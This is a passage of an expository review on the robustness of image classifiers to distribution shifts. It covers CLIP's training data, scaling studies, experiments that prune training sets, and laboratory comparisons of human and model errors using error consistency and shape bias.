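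They also sorted ImageNet photographs by what makes them difficult, such as unusual poses or partly hidden objects, and divided each model's error on these photographs by its overall error. CLIP had the lower ratios, but its overall error is higher, so a ratio of 1.5 would mean an error of about 50 per cent for CLIP, while a ratio of 2 would mean only 29 per cent for a supervised model. A user who needs the right label on a hard ImageNet photograph may well be better off with the supervised model.

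More recent work still controls for standard accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger networks lose less accuracy when images change. It then computed the partial correlation between model size and accuracy on changed images, which is the correlation that remains after subtracting what standard accuracy predicts. In one family of transformers, this partial correlation was −0.358. The bigger networks had done better because they were more accurate in general. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same correction to language models to check whether a model that does well on one shifted test also does well on another.

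Natural shifts remain a problem for newer vision-language models, such as those that answer questions about pictures. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) cites several recent benchmarks in which changes to the input made such models fail. According to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), researchers have rarely tested these models on difficult natural images, especially for tasks other than classification.

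### From a million images to 22 billion

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet photographs altered with random colour changes, two kinds of overlaid geometric patterns, manipulations involving objects from another dataset, and standard corruptions. They measured each model's failure rate, the share of images it had classified correctly that it got wrong once they were altered. ImageNet-R has no unaltered originals, so they estimated the failure rate there from the drop in accuracy.

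The average failure rate, in per cent, followed

failure rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

The formula gives a failure rate of about 36.6 per cent at a million images (55.53 − 18.96, since the logarithm is 6) and about 27.1 per cent at a billion. A thousandfold increase in images is therefore associated with a drop of 9.5 points. According to the formula, a failure rate of 10 per cent would take about 260 trillion images.

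Most of these changes are synthetic distortions, and ImageNet-R is a natural shift. Nobody optimised them against the model under test, although Zimmerli and colleagues call them adversarial attacks. The formula therefore can't be compared with the robust accuracies on RobustBench. They leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

Even for fixed changes, the formula probably overstates what data do. In these 36 models, the logarithms of dataset size and model size have a correlation of 0.59, because developers usually train larger models on larger collections. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, they obtained

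failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters).

With model size held constant, a thousand times as many images now reduce the failure rate by only 1.4 points, while ten times as many parameters reduce it by 12.5 points. Zimmerli and colleagues point out that the simpler formula is useful in practice, since nobody can train a huge model well on a tiny dataset.

Their failure rate excludes images that a model got wrong from the start, but it does not adjust for standard accuracy. Failure rates fall as models get more accurate, even if effective robustness stays at zero. On the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted, a model with 70 per cent standard accuracy scores 30 per cent on the shifted sets, so it loses 57 per cent of its correct answers. A model with 90 per cent standard accuracy scores 54 per cent and loses 40 per cent of its correct answers. Better classification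 in general could therefore explain some of the trend with data and model size.

Individual models can also differ greatly from the formula's predictions. DINOv2, a family of networks from Meta, learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected images. The formula predicts a failure rate of about 30 per cent for that many images, but the largest DINOv2 network had a rate of 10.3 per cent, the lowest of all 36 models. Two models trained on 22 billion images, about 155 times as many, had failure rates close to this but no lower. Most CLIP models did worse than the formula predicts, though among those with the same network design, the ones trained on more data almost always did better.

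Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the careful selection of DINOv2's images and the lower quality of captioned web images. That is plausible, but their testing method may also have contributed. The CLIP models classified photographs from category names alone, while many of the others had at least a final layer trained on ImageNet.

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested six people on photographs from ten easily distinguished categories, overlaid with a geometric pattern at four levels of opacity, the lowest being no pattern. The people were more than 93 per cent accurate at every level. At the highest, the best of five models was about 87 per cent accurate. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly with even a faint pattern, but one fine-tuned on similar patterns was nearly as accurate as the people. In separate tests, such fine-tuning also helped with new shapes and rotations of the pattern, but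 not with new colours.

The test used only 25 photographs per level, and the researchers picked this pattern because it had caused the most errors in some of the models. A pattern chosen for its effect on people might have given a smaller gap. Still, people needed no practice with the patterns, while the ResNet-50 had to train on them to get similar results.

### Factors that change together

Trained models differ in many ways at once, and statistics can only partly separate the effects of those differences. The two JFT-300M networks, with effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points, differ in design and training method as well as in how the images were used. CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in the number and source of its training images, its use of captions, and how it assigns labels. DINOv2 combines selected images with a different training objective, and the best DINOv2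 model is also one of the larger models in the comparison.

Adding more models to a comparison doesn't necessarily make it more informative. Four of the 36 that Zimmerli and colleagues tested are DINOv2 networks trained on the same collection, and another four share a collection of 22 billion images, so the survey compares far fewer than 36 independent datasets. Poorly documented collections add to the problem, since a large one may contain pictures much like those in a supposedly shifted test. To find out which of these factors produces robustness, researchers have to train models that differ in only one of them. They later used experiments of this kind to trace CLIP's gains mainly to its training images.

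## Controlled changes to the training set: size, variety or overlap with the test

To find out why CLIP is more robust to natural shifts than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes: the number of training images, where those images came from, the captions used in training, the written prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a network for matching each image with its own caption and not with other captions. (OpenAI had already found that the design and size of the network made little difference.)

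### The same photographs with and without captions

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed photographs with both category labels and their original text. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and an older release of ImageNet lists the web addresses of its 14 million images. Fang and colleagues picked out the Flickr images in the standard training set and downloaded each one's title, description and tags. After they removed images with profane text, 463,622 photographs remained, a set they called ImageNet-Captions. For 94 per cent of these photographs, the text includes the category name.

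They then trained a ResNet-50 on these photographs, once with captions, as in CLIP, and once with category labels. Training with labels gave higher standard accuracy (48.7 per cent, compared with 31.5 for captions). But on most of the natural shifts, both kinds of model lay close to the same line, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text half of OpenAI's model, which had already been trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

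In the accuracies that Crabbé and colleagues collected, the network trained on ImageNet-Captions averages 9.9 per cent on the five shifted test sets, while the CLIP ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M averages 18 per cent, although their standard accuracies are almost the same. Both networks learned from Flickr pictures and their captions, so the captions can't account for the difference.

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the YFCC images but removing nearly all the language. They first trained a network on the 14.8 million images alone, teaching it to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet category names, which gave 1.7 million images exactly one label each, and fine-tuned the network on those labels. It reached 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and an average of 18.8 per cent on shifted data, compared with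 37.9 and 19.9 per cent for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

Prompts and the contrastive loss were no better explanations. In over a hundred experiments with different prompts, some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

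Crabbé and colleagues found a matching difference inside the networks. In most robust CLIP models, a few values in the final layer are far larger than the rest, often by several orders of magnitude. The CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions have no such outliers, although they represent about as rich a range of concepts as the robust models. Captions therefore seem to enrich what a network represents without making it robust. The outliers are an imperfect sign of robustness, though, because fine-tuning a robust model on ImageNet removes the outliers but only part of its robustness.

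### Why a random fraction stays on the same line

YFCC-15M is 32 times as large as ImageNet-Captions, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of the images' source from the effect of their number. To rule out size as the explanation, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments by Taori, Miller and their colleagues, in which networks trained on random fractions of a dataset lost accuracy but stayed on the same line.

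Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, derived this result for a linear classifier with two classes. The training data have a pattern θ that separates the classes, and the two test sets have patterns θ₁ and θ₂ of their own. On the probit scale, the accuracy on test set i is approximately

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on test i) = cos(θᵢ, θ) · ρᵢ · k.

The cosine measures how well the training pattern lines up with the pattern of that test set, and ρᵢ measures how clearly the test set's classes stand out from the noise. The factor k grows with the number of training examples and also depends on the training algorithm, but it is the same for both test sets. When we divide one accuracy by the other, k cancels and leaves

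slope = cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / [cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁].

Suppose cos(θᵢ, θ) · ρᵢ is 2 for the standard test and 1 for the shifted one. With k = 0.5, the accuracies are 84 and 69 per cent. If more data from the same source doubles k, they rise to 98 and 84 per cent, but the slope is still one half. Changing the slope requires training data with a pattern that lines up better with the shifted test.

In this model, all the training examples share a single pattern, so it has no rare subgroups that only a large sample would contain. We therefore can't use it to rule out that size matters when data has such subgroups. Evidence from real networks is somewhat broader. Nguyen and colleagues cite OpenCLIP's developers, who noted that their models trained on 15 million images or fewer followed the same trend as OpenAI's models trained on 400 million.

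### Choosing and mixing web sources

The best source of training images depended on the test. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on images from six sources: 15 million each from YFCC, LAION and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, 12 million each from CC-12M and the discussion site Reddit, and 5 million from Wikipedia. On ImageNetV2, all six produced nearly the same line. Shutterstock was best on sketches and Reddit on ObjectNet, while LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock were clearly ahead on ImageNet-R. The carefully curated Wikipedia images had no general advantage.

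Mixing two sources did not combine these strengths. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the resulting line fell between the lines for 15 million images from each source alone. Using all 30 million images gave almost the same line. As they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

The linear model explains why a mixture of two sources has a slope between theirs. Mixing the examples averages their patterns, and the slope is a ratio of two quantities that both depend linearly on the pattern. Suppose the first source contributes 2 to the standard test score and 1 to the shifted test score, for a slope of 0.5, and the second contributes 2 and 1.6, for a slope of 0.8. An equal mixture contributes 2 and 1.3, so its slope is 0.65.

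Nguyen and colleagues conclude that adding sources dilutes the robustness of the best one. This is true for any single test, but the best source differs from test to test, so someone who doesn't know which shift to expect may prefer a mixture that is second best on every test. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) found a similar trade-off in driving models. Training in two environments instead of one raised accuracy in one unfamiliar urban setting from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent. With three environments, accuracy in another unfamiliar setting fell from 99.1 to 94.1 per cent.

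In more recent work, too, the size of the training set mattered less than how it was selected. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four large CLIP models that they describe as identical except for their training sets. The model trained on several curated sources did better under every kind of image change they tried, whereas a very large collection without quality control brought little benefit. On ImageNet-R, the four models' failure rates were close, between 6.3 and 9.5 per cent. Because there were only four collections and they differed in several respects, it is hard to say which part of the curation helped.

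*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) compared networks that judge the similarity of tissue samples across datasets. Networks trained on over 100 million image tiles did about as well as those trained on far fewer.

*TuringViT* (2026) appears to show the opposite, but it reports accuracy, not effective robustness. It trained the same CLIP-like network on 20, 100 and 850 million curated image-text pairs. Accuracy rose on all six ImageNet tests, especially on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and showed no sign of levelling off. Its developers take this as evidence that scaling up data mainly helps with distribution shifts. But accuracy on shifted data also rises when a model moves up its line with no gain in effective robustness, especially on ImageNet-A, where the line is steep. Each network also made ten passes through its data, so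 the largest set came with over forty times as much training as the smallest.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

A model trained on a web collection may do well on sketches simply because the collection contains the test sketches or very similar pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. They measured similarity by comparing images' representations in a CLIP model. Accuracy was about 35 per cent on test sketches with no close match in the training data and as high as 69 per cent on duplicated ones.

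This correlation could have other causes, since common objects are both easier to recognise and more likely to have close matches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore changed the training data. They first removed repeated images from LAION, which left about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test image, they then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet's training set. The remaining collection was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is, but was still more than a hundred times as large as ImageNet.

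After 8.3 million close matches to ImageNet-Sketch were deleted from the training set, a CLIP model trained from scratch on the remaining images scored 44.78 per cent on the sketches, down from 50.21 per cent. For ImageNet-R, deleting 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 69.48 per cent. ObjectNet had far fewer close matches, about 266,000, and removing them changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. With the close matches to all six test sets deleted, 12.4 million images in total, the model still scored 44.12 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.88 per cent on ImageNet-R.

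The first of these models had a standard accuracy of 68.34 per cent. An ordinary ImageNet model with that accuracy would score roughly 14 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch, so most of the advantage survived, and near-copies explain only a small part of it. But the method doesn't remove everything relevant. For a test sketch of a dog, it removes very similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats, chairs and ships in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this, and asked whether a model could combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog.

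### Removing a whole style

The following year, much the same group tried to remove the sketches altogether. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand. They counted an image as natural if it kept the fine texture of a photograph, as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings and paintings, and as ambiguous if it mixed the two or fitted neither. They then trained classifiers on some of these labels and set the thresholds so that 98 per cent of the images assigned to each style would belong to it. From the 200 million LAION images, they obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

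A CLIP model trained on the 57 million natural images averaged 39.72 per cent on the cleaned natural tests but 17.81 per cent on the cleaned rendition tests. The researchers replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, keeping the total the same. Accuracy on renditions more than doubled, to 40.78 per cent, while accuracy on natural images fell slightly, to 38.97 per cent. A model trained on a random 57 million LAION images, which include some renditions, scored 39.58 per cent on renditions.

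Adding more photographs did not make up for the lack of drawings and other renditions. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. On most rendition tests, the model trained only on photographs had about 40 per cent of the accuracy of a model trained on the same number of random LAION images, and this ratio hardly changed with the size of the training set. Photographs still helped somewhat, because models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests.

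*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet, its accuracy declined on datasets further from ImageNet.

The 2023 and 2024 results can both be true because the two experiments removed different images. According to the second study's classifiers, clear renditions made up at least 7.9 per cent of LAION before pruning and at least 6.4 per cent of the first study's most heavily pruned collection. Given the two collections' sizes, about three quarters of the clear renditions survived the pruning. A model can therefore do well without close matches to the test sketches if it has learned from millions of other drawings, but do badly if it has learned from none. The 2024 result mainly challenges the interpretation that CLIP can handle styles absent from its training data, although the paper presents it as a direct challenge to the earlier result.

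### Sketches of other things

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested the question about cats and dogs. They started with ImageNet-Captions and other photographs, then added selected images from DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same categories in photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They kept the training sets similar in size and tested every model on the same sketches. Most of the models had been trained on the sketched categories only in other styles.

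| Training images | Accuracy on the held-out sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs, sketches of other categories on the answer list | 19.2 |
| Photographs, sketches of categories not on the answer list | 27.1 |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs, other styles, sketches of other categories on the answer list | 28.1 |
| Photographs, other styles, sketches of categories not on the answer list | 36.9 |
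| Photographs, other styles, sketches that include the held-out categories | 44.3 |

Training on other styles raised accuracy from 19.5 to 30.1 per cent even without any DomainNet sketches. Sketches of other objects also helped, but only if those objects weren't among the possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a model trained on sketches of cats but not of dogs may learn that a sketch always shows one of the categories it has seen sketched, and so may label a sketch of a dog as a cat.

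The percentages resemble those from the larger experiments. Training on photographs alone gave 44 per cent of the best accuracy in the table, and adding other styles and unrelated sketches raised this to 83 per cent. In the 2024 study, the natural-only model also reached 44 per cent of the accuracy of the model trained on 13 million renditions. In the 2023 study, where pruning left other styles and unrelated sketches in the training set, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was 89 per cent of its value before pruning. The test sets and models differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the pattern is the same. Kempf and colleagues likewise suggest that the ability to recombine familiar objects and styles could explain the 2023 result.

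Kempf and colleagues also found that CLIP models were consistently more accurate on shifted images than classifiers trained on labels, although both improved with more varied styles. They think richer captions may explain CLIP's advantage. This result counts slightly against the conclusion of Fang and colleagues that language hardly matters.

### Rare pairings and misleading backgrounds

Recombination has limits even within one style. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words appear together in LAION-400M's captions. They compared this with chance by computing the pointwise mutual information,

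PMI = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

where p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of the two words and p(a, b) is the frequency of the pair. If two words each appear in 1 per cent of captions, chance alone would put them together in one caption in 10,000. If they actually appear together in one in 1,000, the PMI is log 10. Dividing by the individual frequencies separates the effect of a rare pairing from the effect of a rare object.

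Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 images, each pairing an ImageNet object with something else, and tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Its accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.97. Accuracy was 14 points higher on the 5 per cent of images with the most common pairings than on the 5 per cent with the rarest. Using the largest of four networks reduced the gap only slightly, from 14.8 points to 13.4.

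Generated pictures of odd pairings might be harder to recognise, even for people. To check this, Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs, and the gap was still 10 points. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but made almost no difference on the generated images. The model had become robust to pasted objects, but not to unusual pairings in general.

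A larger collection would contain more of these pairings, but it couldn't realistically cover them all. The 21,718 words in Qu and Xie's list make about 236 million pairs and many more combinations of three. However, a model doesn't need an example of every pair. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP models on combinations of objects that never appeared together in their training data. The models did better when the individual objects had appeared more often. So frequent exposure to the parts helps with new combinations, although familiar combinations remain easier.

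Backgrounds are a common case of such pairings. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million images, classified 88.3 per cent of waterbirds correctly against water but only 70.1 per cent against land. A different model depended less on the background, even though it was trained on only 12 million images. CounterAnimal, a later set of real photographs, separates animals in common settings from those in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP models do reasonably well on the first group and significantly worse on the second.

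The drop on CounterAnimal isn't all due to backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that removing the backgrounds hardly changed the gaps for two CLIP models, which were around 10 and 6 points. Animals photographed in unusual places may also be in unusual poses or partly hidden. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticises CounterAnimal's two groups as too coarse and introduces a set of images that separately vary an object's background, viewpoint, size and position.

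Web training seems to reduce the problem somewhat. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models were less easily misled by irrelevant visual cues than linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP models did better. They were considerably worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with text in the image.

### Coverage or features that generalise

To be usefully diverse for drawings and paintings, a training set mostly has to cover the style of the test, or at least similar styles, but not every object in that style. In Kempf and colleagues' experiment, the best sensible training set (all styles, including the tested categories) beat the worst (photographs only) by 24.8 points. Adding other styles to the photographs closed 10.6 points of that gap, and adding sketches of unrelated objects as well brought the total to 17.4 points, or 70 per cent. The models therefore learned something that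 carried over to new combinations of style and object, but closing the remaining 30 per cent required sketches of the tested categories.

Training on other styles didn't help much with doodles, which had too little in common with them. After training on doodles of some categories and on all the other styles, a model correctly classified 50.7 per cent of new doodles from those categories, but only 1.7 per cent of doodles from other categories. Removing style names from the captions didn't help. Inside the network, doodles shared fewer neurons with other pictures of the same object than the other styles did, so the model could make little use of what it had learned from photographs of dogs, for example, when classifying doodles of dogs.

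Robustness to a single kind of change can also fall sharply as the change gets stronger. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean handwritten digits and digits with slight noise. Among ResNet-50s trained in the standard way, those that did best at four times that noise level were 97.4 per cent accurate there, but 84.0 per cent accurate at five times the level and 54.8 per cent at six times. Training on more noise levels reduced the problem but did not solve it. Li and colleagues also found that CLIP models adapted to a new task could lose more accuracy than networks trained from scratch, even under a mild shift, when that kind of shift was rare in CLIP's original training.

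The case for features that generalise is stronger for photographs. The natural-only model from 2024 had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on all of LAION, so drawings contribute little there. Near-copies also contribute little, as the 2023 deletions showed. But the web also contains many photographs of chairs lying on their sides and kettles seen from above, and no one has trained a comparable model without them. Doing so would require a classifier that recognises unusual viewpoints as reliably as the 2024 classifiers recognised drawings. It isn't clear what such a classifier should look for in the case of ImageNet-A, because the only thing its photographs have in common is that an older network misclassified them.

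## The 2021 laboratory comparison of people and models

Few of the test sets in the previous sections come with human scores. People can probably recognise a chair lying on its side, but with enough blur or noise they make mistakes too. In 2018, vision researchers in Tübingen, Germany, found that people recognised such degraded pictures much more accurately than the networks of the time. By 2021, several models trained on large datasets had matched people's accuracy, though they still tended to fail on different pictures from those people got wrong.

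### People well ahead in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and three ImageNet networks on photographs distorted in twelve ways, most at several strengths. Across 82,880 trials, people and networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour pictures. People did slightly better on low contrast and on two changes to the image's spatial frequencies, and had a larger lead on noise, blur, rotation and "eidolons", which jumble a picture locally. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) had already reported that people did better than networks on distorted images shown for only a tenth of a second.

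The networks' answers also became concentrated in a few categories as the distortions grew stronger. ResNet-152, for example, labelled almost every very noisy picture "bottle", while people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories.

The networks had never trained on such pictures, so Geirhos and colleagues trained new ones on distorted images. Each new network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, but the training seldom improved its accuracy on the others. For example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, although the two look much alike to people. Training on eight kinds of image at once gave high accuracy on all eight, but only 11 to 14 per cent on a type of noise left out of training. Chance was about 6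 per cent, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70 per cent.

People had no experience of many of these distortions either, so experience with each one can't explain their lead over the networks. But the new networks trained on only about a fifth of ImageNet, so the experiment couldn't show what a far larger training set would do.

### Ninety observers and 52 models

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 human observers on 17 sets of altered images. The observers completed 85,120 trials. Twelve sets contained the distortions from 2018, and the other five contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs restyled as paintings, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

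Observers sat in a darkened room and assigned each picture to one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The categories were broad because most people can't name a hundred breeds of dog, as an ImageNet classifier has to. For the ImageNet models, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the fine categories within each everyday category and took the everyday category with the highest average as the model's answer.

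Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and a pattern of noise, called a mask, followed immediately. Most image networks go from pixels to label in a single pass. The brain also has feedback connections, through which later stages of processing can influence earlier ones. A brief exposure and a mask limit that feedback, so the comparison is closer to one between two single-pass systems. People need very little time for ordinary pictures: in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), their accuracy after 100 milliseconds was about 92 per cent of their accuracy after two seconds. (The human data for silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict images came from an earlier study that used 300 milliseconds.)

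In the 2018 experiment, different observers saw different images. That was enough to measure average accuracy, but not to show whether two people fail on the same images. For the 2021 study, the researchers collected new data on the twelve distortions and showed the same images to several observers. Each of the 17 sets had only four to ten observers, but the laboratory let the researchers control timing, screen settings and viewing distance in a way that an online survey does not.

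The 52 models included 24 standard ImageNet networks, as well as self-supervised networks, vision transformers and adversarially trained networks. Twelve of the models had trained on datasets larger than the standard ImageNet set, containing 14 million to 940 million images.

### How to measure whether two observers fail on the same images

To compare failures, the researchers used error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, had introduced for this purpose. Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Error consistency is then

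κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the images.

Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 images right. By chance, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so chance agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 80 images, they share ten of their 20 failures, compared with the four expected by chance, and κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. κ would be 1 if they shared all 20 failures and −0.25 if they shared none, because they would still agree on 60 images.

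*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as the proportion of images on which one observer copies the other. For two equally accurate observers, κ would be 0.375 if one copied the other on 37.5 per cent of the images and answered the rest independently.

The highest possible κ is lower when accuracies differ, so a model can get a low κ just by being much more or much less accurate than people. For example, if a person gets 80 per cent of images right and a model gets 95 per cent, the model makes only five mistakes per hundred images. Even if the person also gets all five wrong, κ is only 0.35.

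In the 2020 study, ImageNet networks' errors hardly resembled people's. On cue-conflict images, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, while a ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.068 with people. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, had a slightly higher κ with people, 0.080. But the networks' errors closely resembled one another's, and two networks with different designs had a κ of 0.793 on edge drawings.

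### Larger training sets and higher accuracy

By 2021, the best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets. The table gives averages over all 17. SWSL and BiT-M are families of ordinary convolutional networks trained on much larger image collections than usual, and Noisy Student is a large network trained on 300 million images.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy (%) | κ with people |
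|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 1.2 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M | 14 million | 65.4 | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
| ResNeXt-101, SWSL | 940 million | 69.8 | 0.237 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

On average, the large vision transformer was more accurate than people, and Noisy Student was far more accurate. In a regression across all 52 models, training on more than the standard ImageNet set had the largest effect on accuracy. Transformers had no significant overall advantage, but the benefit of extra data depended on the type of network.

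The regression only compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on anything larger, so it doesn't show how accuracy grows with the number of images. Eight of the twelve models in the larger group had trained on 14 million images. The three versions of ResNet-50 in the table suggest that most of the gain came from the first increase in images. Accuracy rose by 9.5 points with about twelve times as many images as ImageNet, and a further 67-fold increase added only 2.3 points. But the training methods also differed, and the study can't separate the effect of size from that of variety.

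One smaller comparison does isolate the effect of one form of variety. Three SimCLR networks, which learn without labels, did unusually well on noise, low contrast and pictures without coarse detail. They had trained on randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of photographs. Ordinary supervised networks trained on the same kinds of copies were just as robust, so the gain came from the altered images rather than the lack of labels.

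### Five sets with more human-like errors, and twelve without

The models that came closest to human accuracy also made the most human-like errors on only five of the 17 sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures. People were more robust than the models on these five sets. On sketches, CLIP and an SWSL network agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another.

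On the other twelve sets, where the best models were more accurate than people, more accurate models did not show higher error consistency with people.

The ceiling on κ could explain part of this contrast. If people get 80 per cent right, the highest possible κ is 0.29 for a model with 40 per cent accuracy, 0.55 for one with 60 per cent and 1 for one with 80 per cent. The ceiling therefore rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people and falls once the model overtakes them. Klein and colleagues point out that many conditions in the 2021 data involved large differences in accuracy. They recommend using images of which people get about half right, because κ then measures the share of copied answers whatever the model's accuracy.

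They also calculated confidence intervals for the 2021 results. The main finding, that people agree with one another more than models agree with people, held up. But the intervals of models ranked next to each other overlapped, so small differences in the last column of the table mean little.

The choice of training data also affects which pictures a network gets wrong. On edge drawings, κ was 0.68 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, which have quite different designs, when both had trained on ImageNet. It was only 0.10 between two ResNet-50s when one had trained on ImageNet and the other on a restyled version of it. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, meaning clues that predict the label in that collection but not elsewhere. On silhouettes, the κ values for the two pairs were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.67.

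### Shape and texture

Texture is one such shortcut. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, created the cue-conflict images to test for it. One of them has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They counted how often an observer chose the category of the shape and how often that of the texture, and ignored all other answers:

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices).

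People's shape bias was 95.9 per cent, while a standard ResNet-50's was 22.1 per cent.

A network can classify many ImageNet photographs without learning shapes. One that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of them. To stop networks from relying on texture, the researchers repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network scored 10 per cent on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81 per cent and was more robust than the standard version to nearly every distortion tested except blur.

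The repainted collection had no more photographs than ImageNet, so the improvement came from variety in a feature that shouldn't affect the label. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent. Training on both collections and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised it to 76.7 per cent.

In the 2021 comparison, adversarial training also increased shape bias. Five ResNet-50s were trained with attack budgets from 0 to 5, where the budget limits the overall length of the change to a picture. Shape bias rose with each increase in the budget, and average κ with people rose from 0.178 to 0.240. But stronger adversarial training made the networks worse on ordinary distortions. Average accuracy was 54.5 per cent with no attacks in training and 50.1 per cent with the largest budget, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees led to a 50 per cent drop in accuracy.

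Later models have reached the human level of shape bias. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested models on the same 17 sets. One was ViT-22B, a very large transformer described in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023). A version trained on 4 billion images had a shape bias of 87 per cent, an accuracy of 80 per cent and a κ of 0.26. Imagen, an image generator that the researchers turned into a classifier, had a shape bias of 99 per cent and an accuracy of 71 per cent. Its κ of 0.31 was the highest of any model they tested but still well below the agreement between people, so a human-like preference for shape is evidently not enough to make a model produce the same errors as people.

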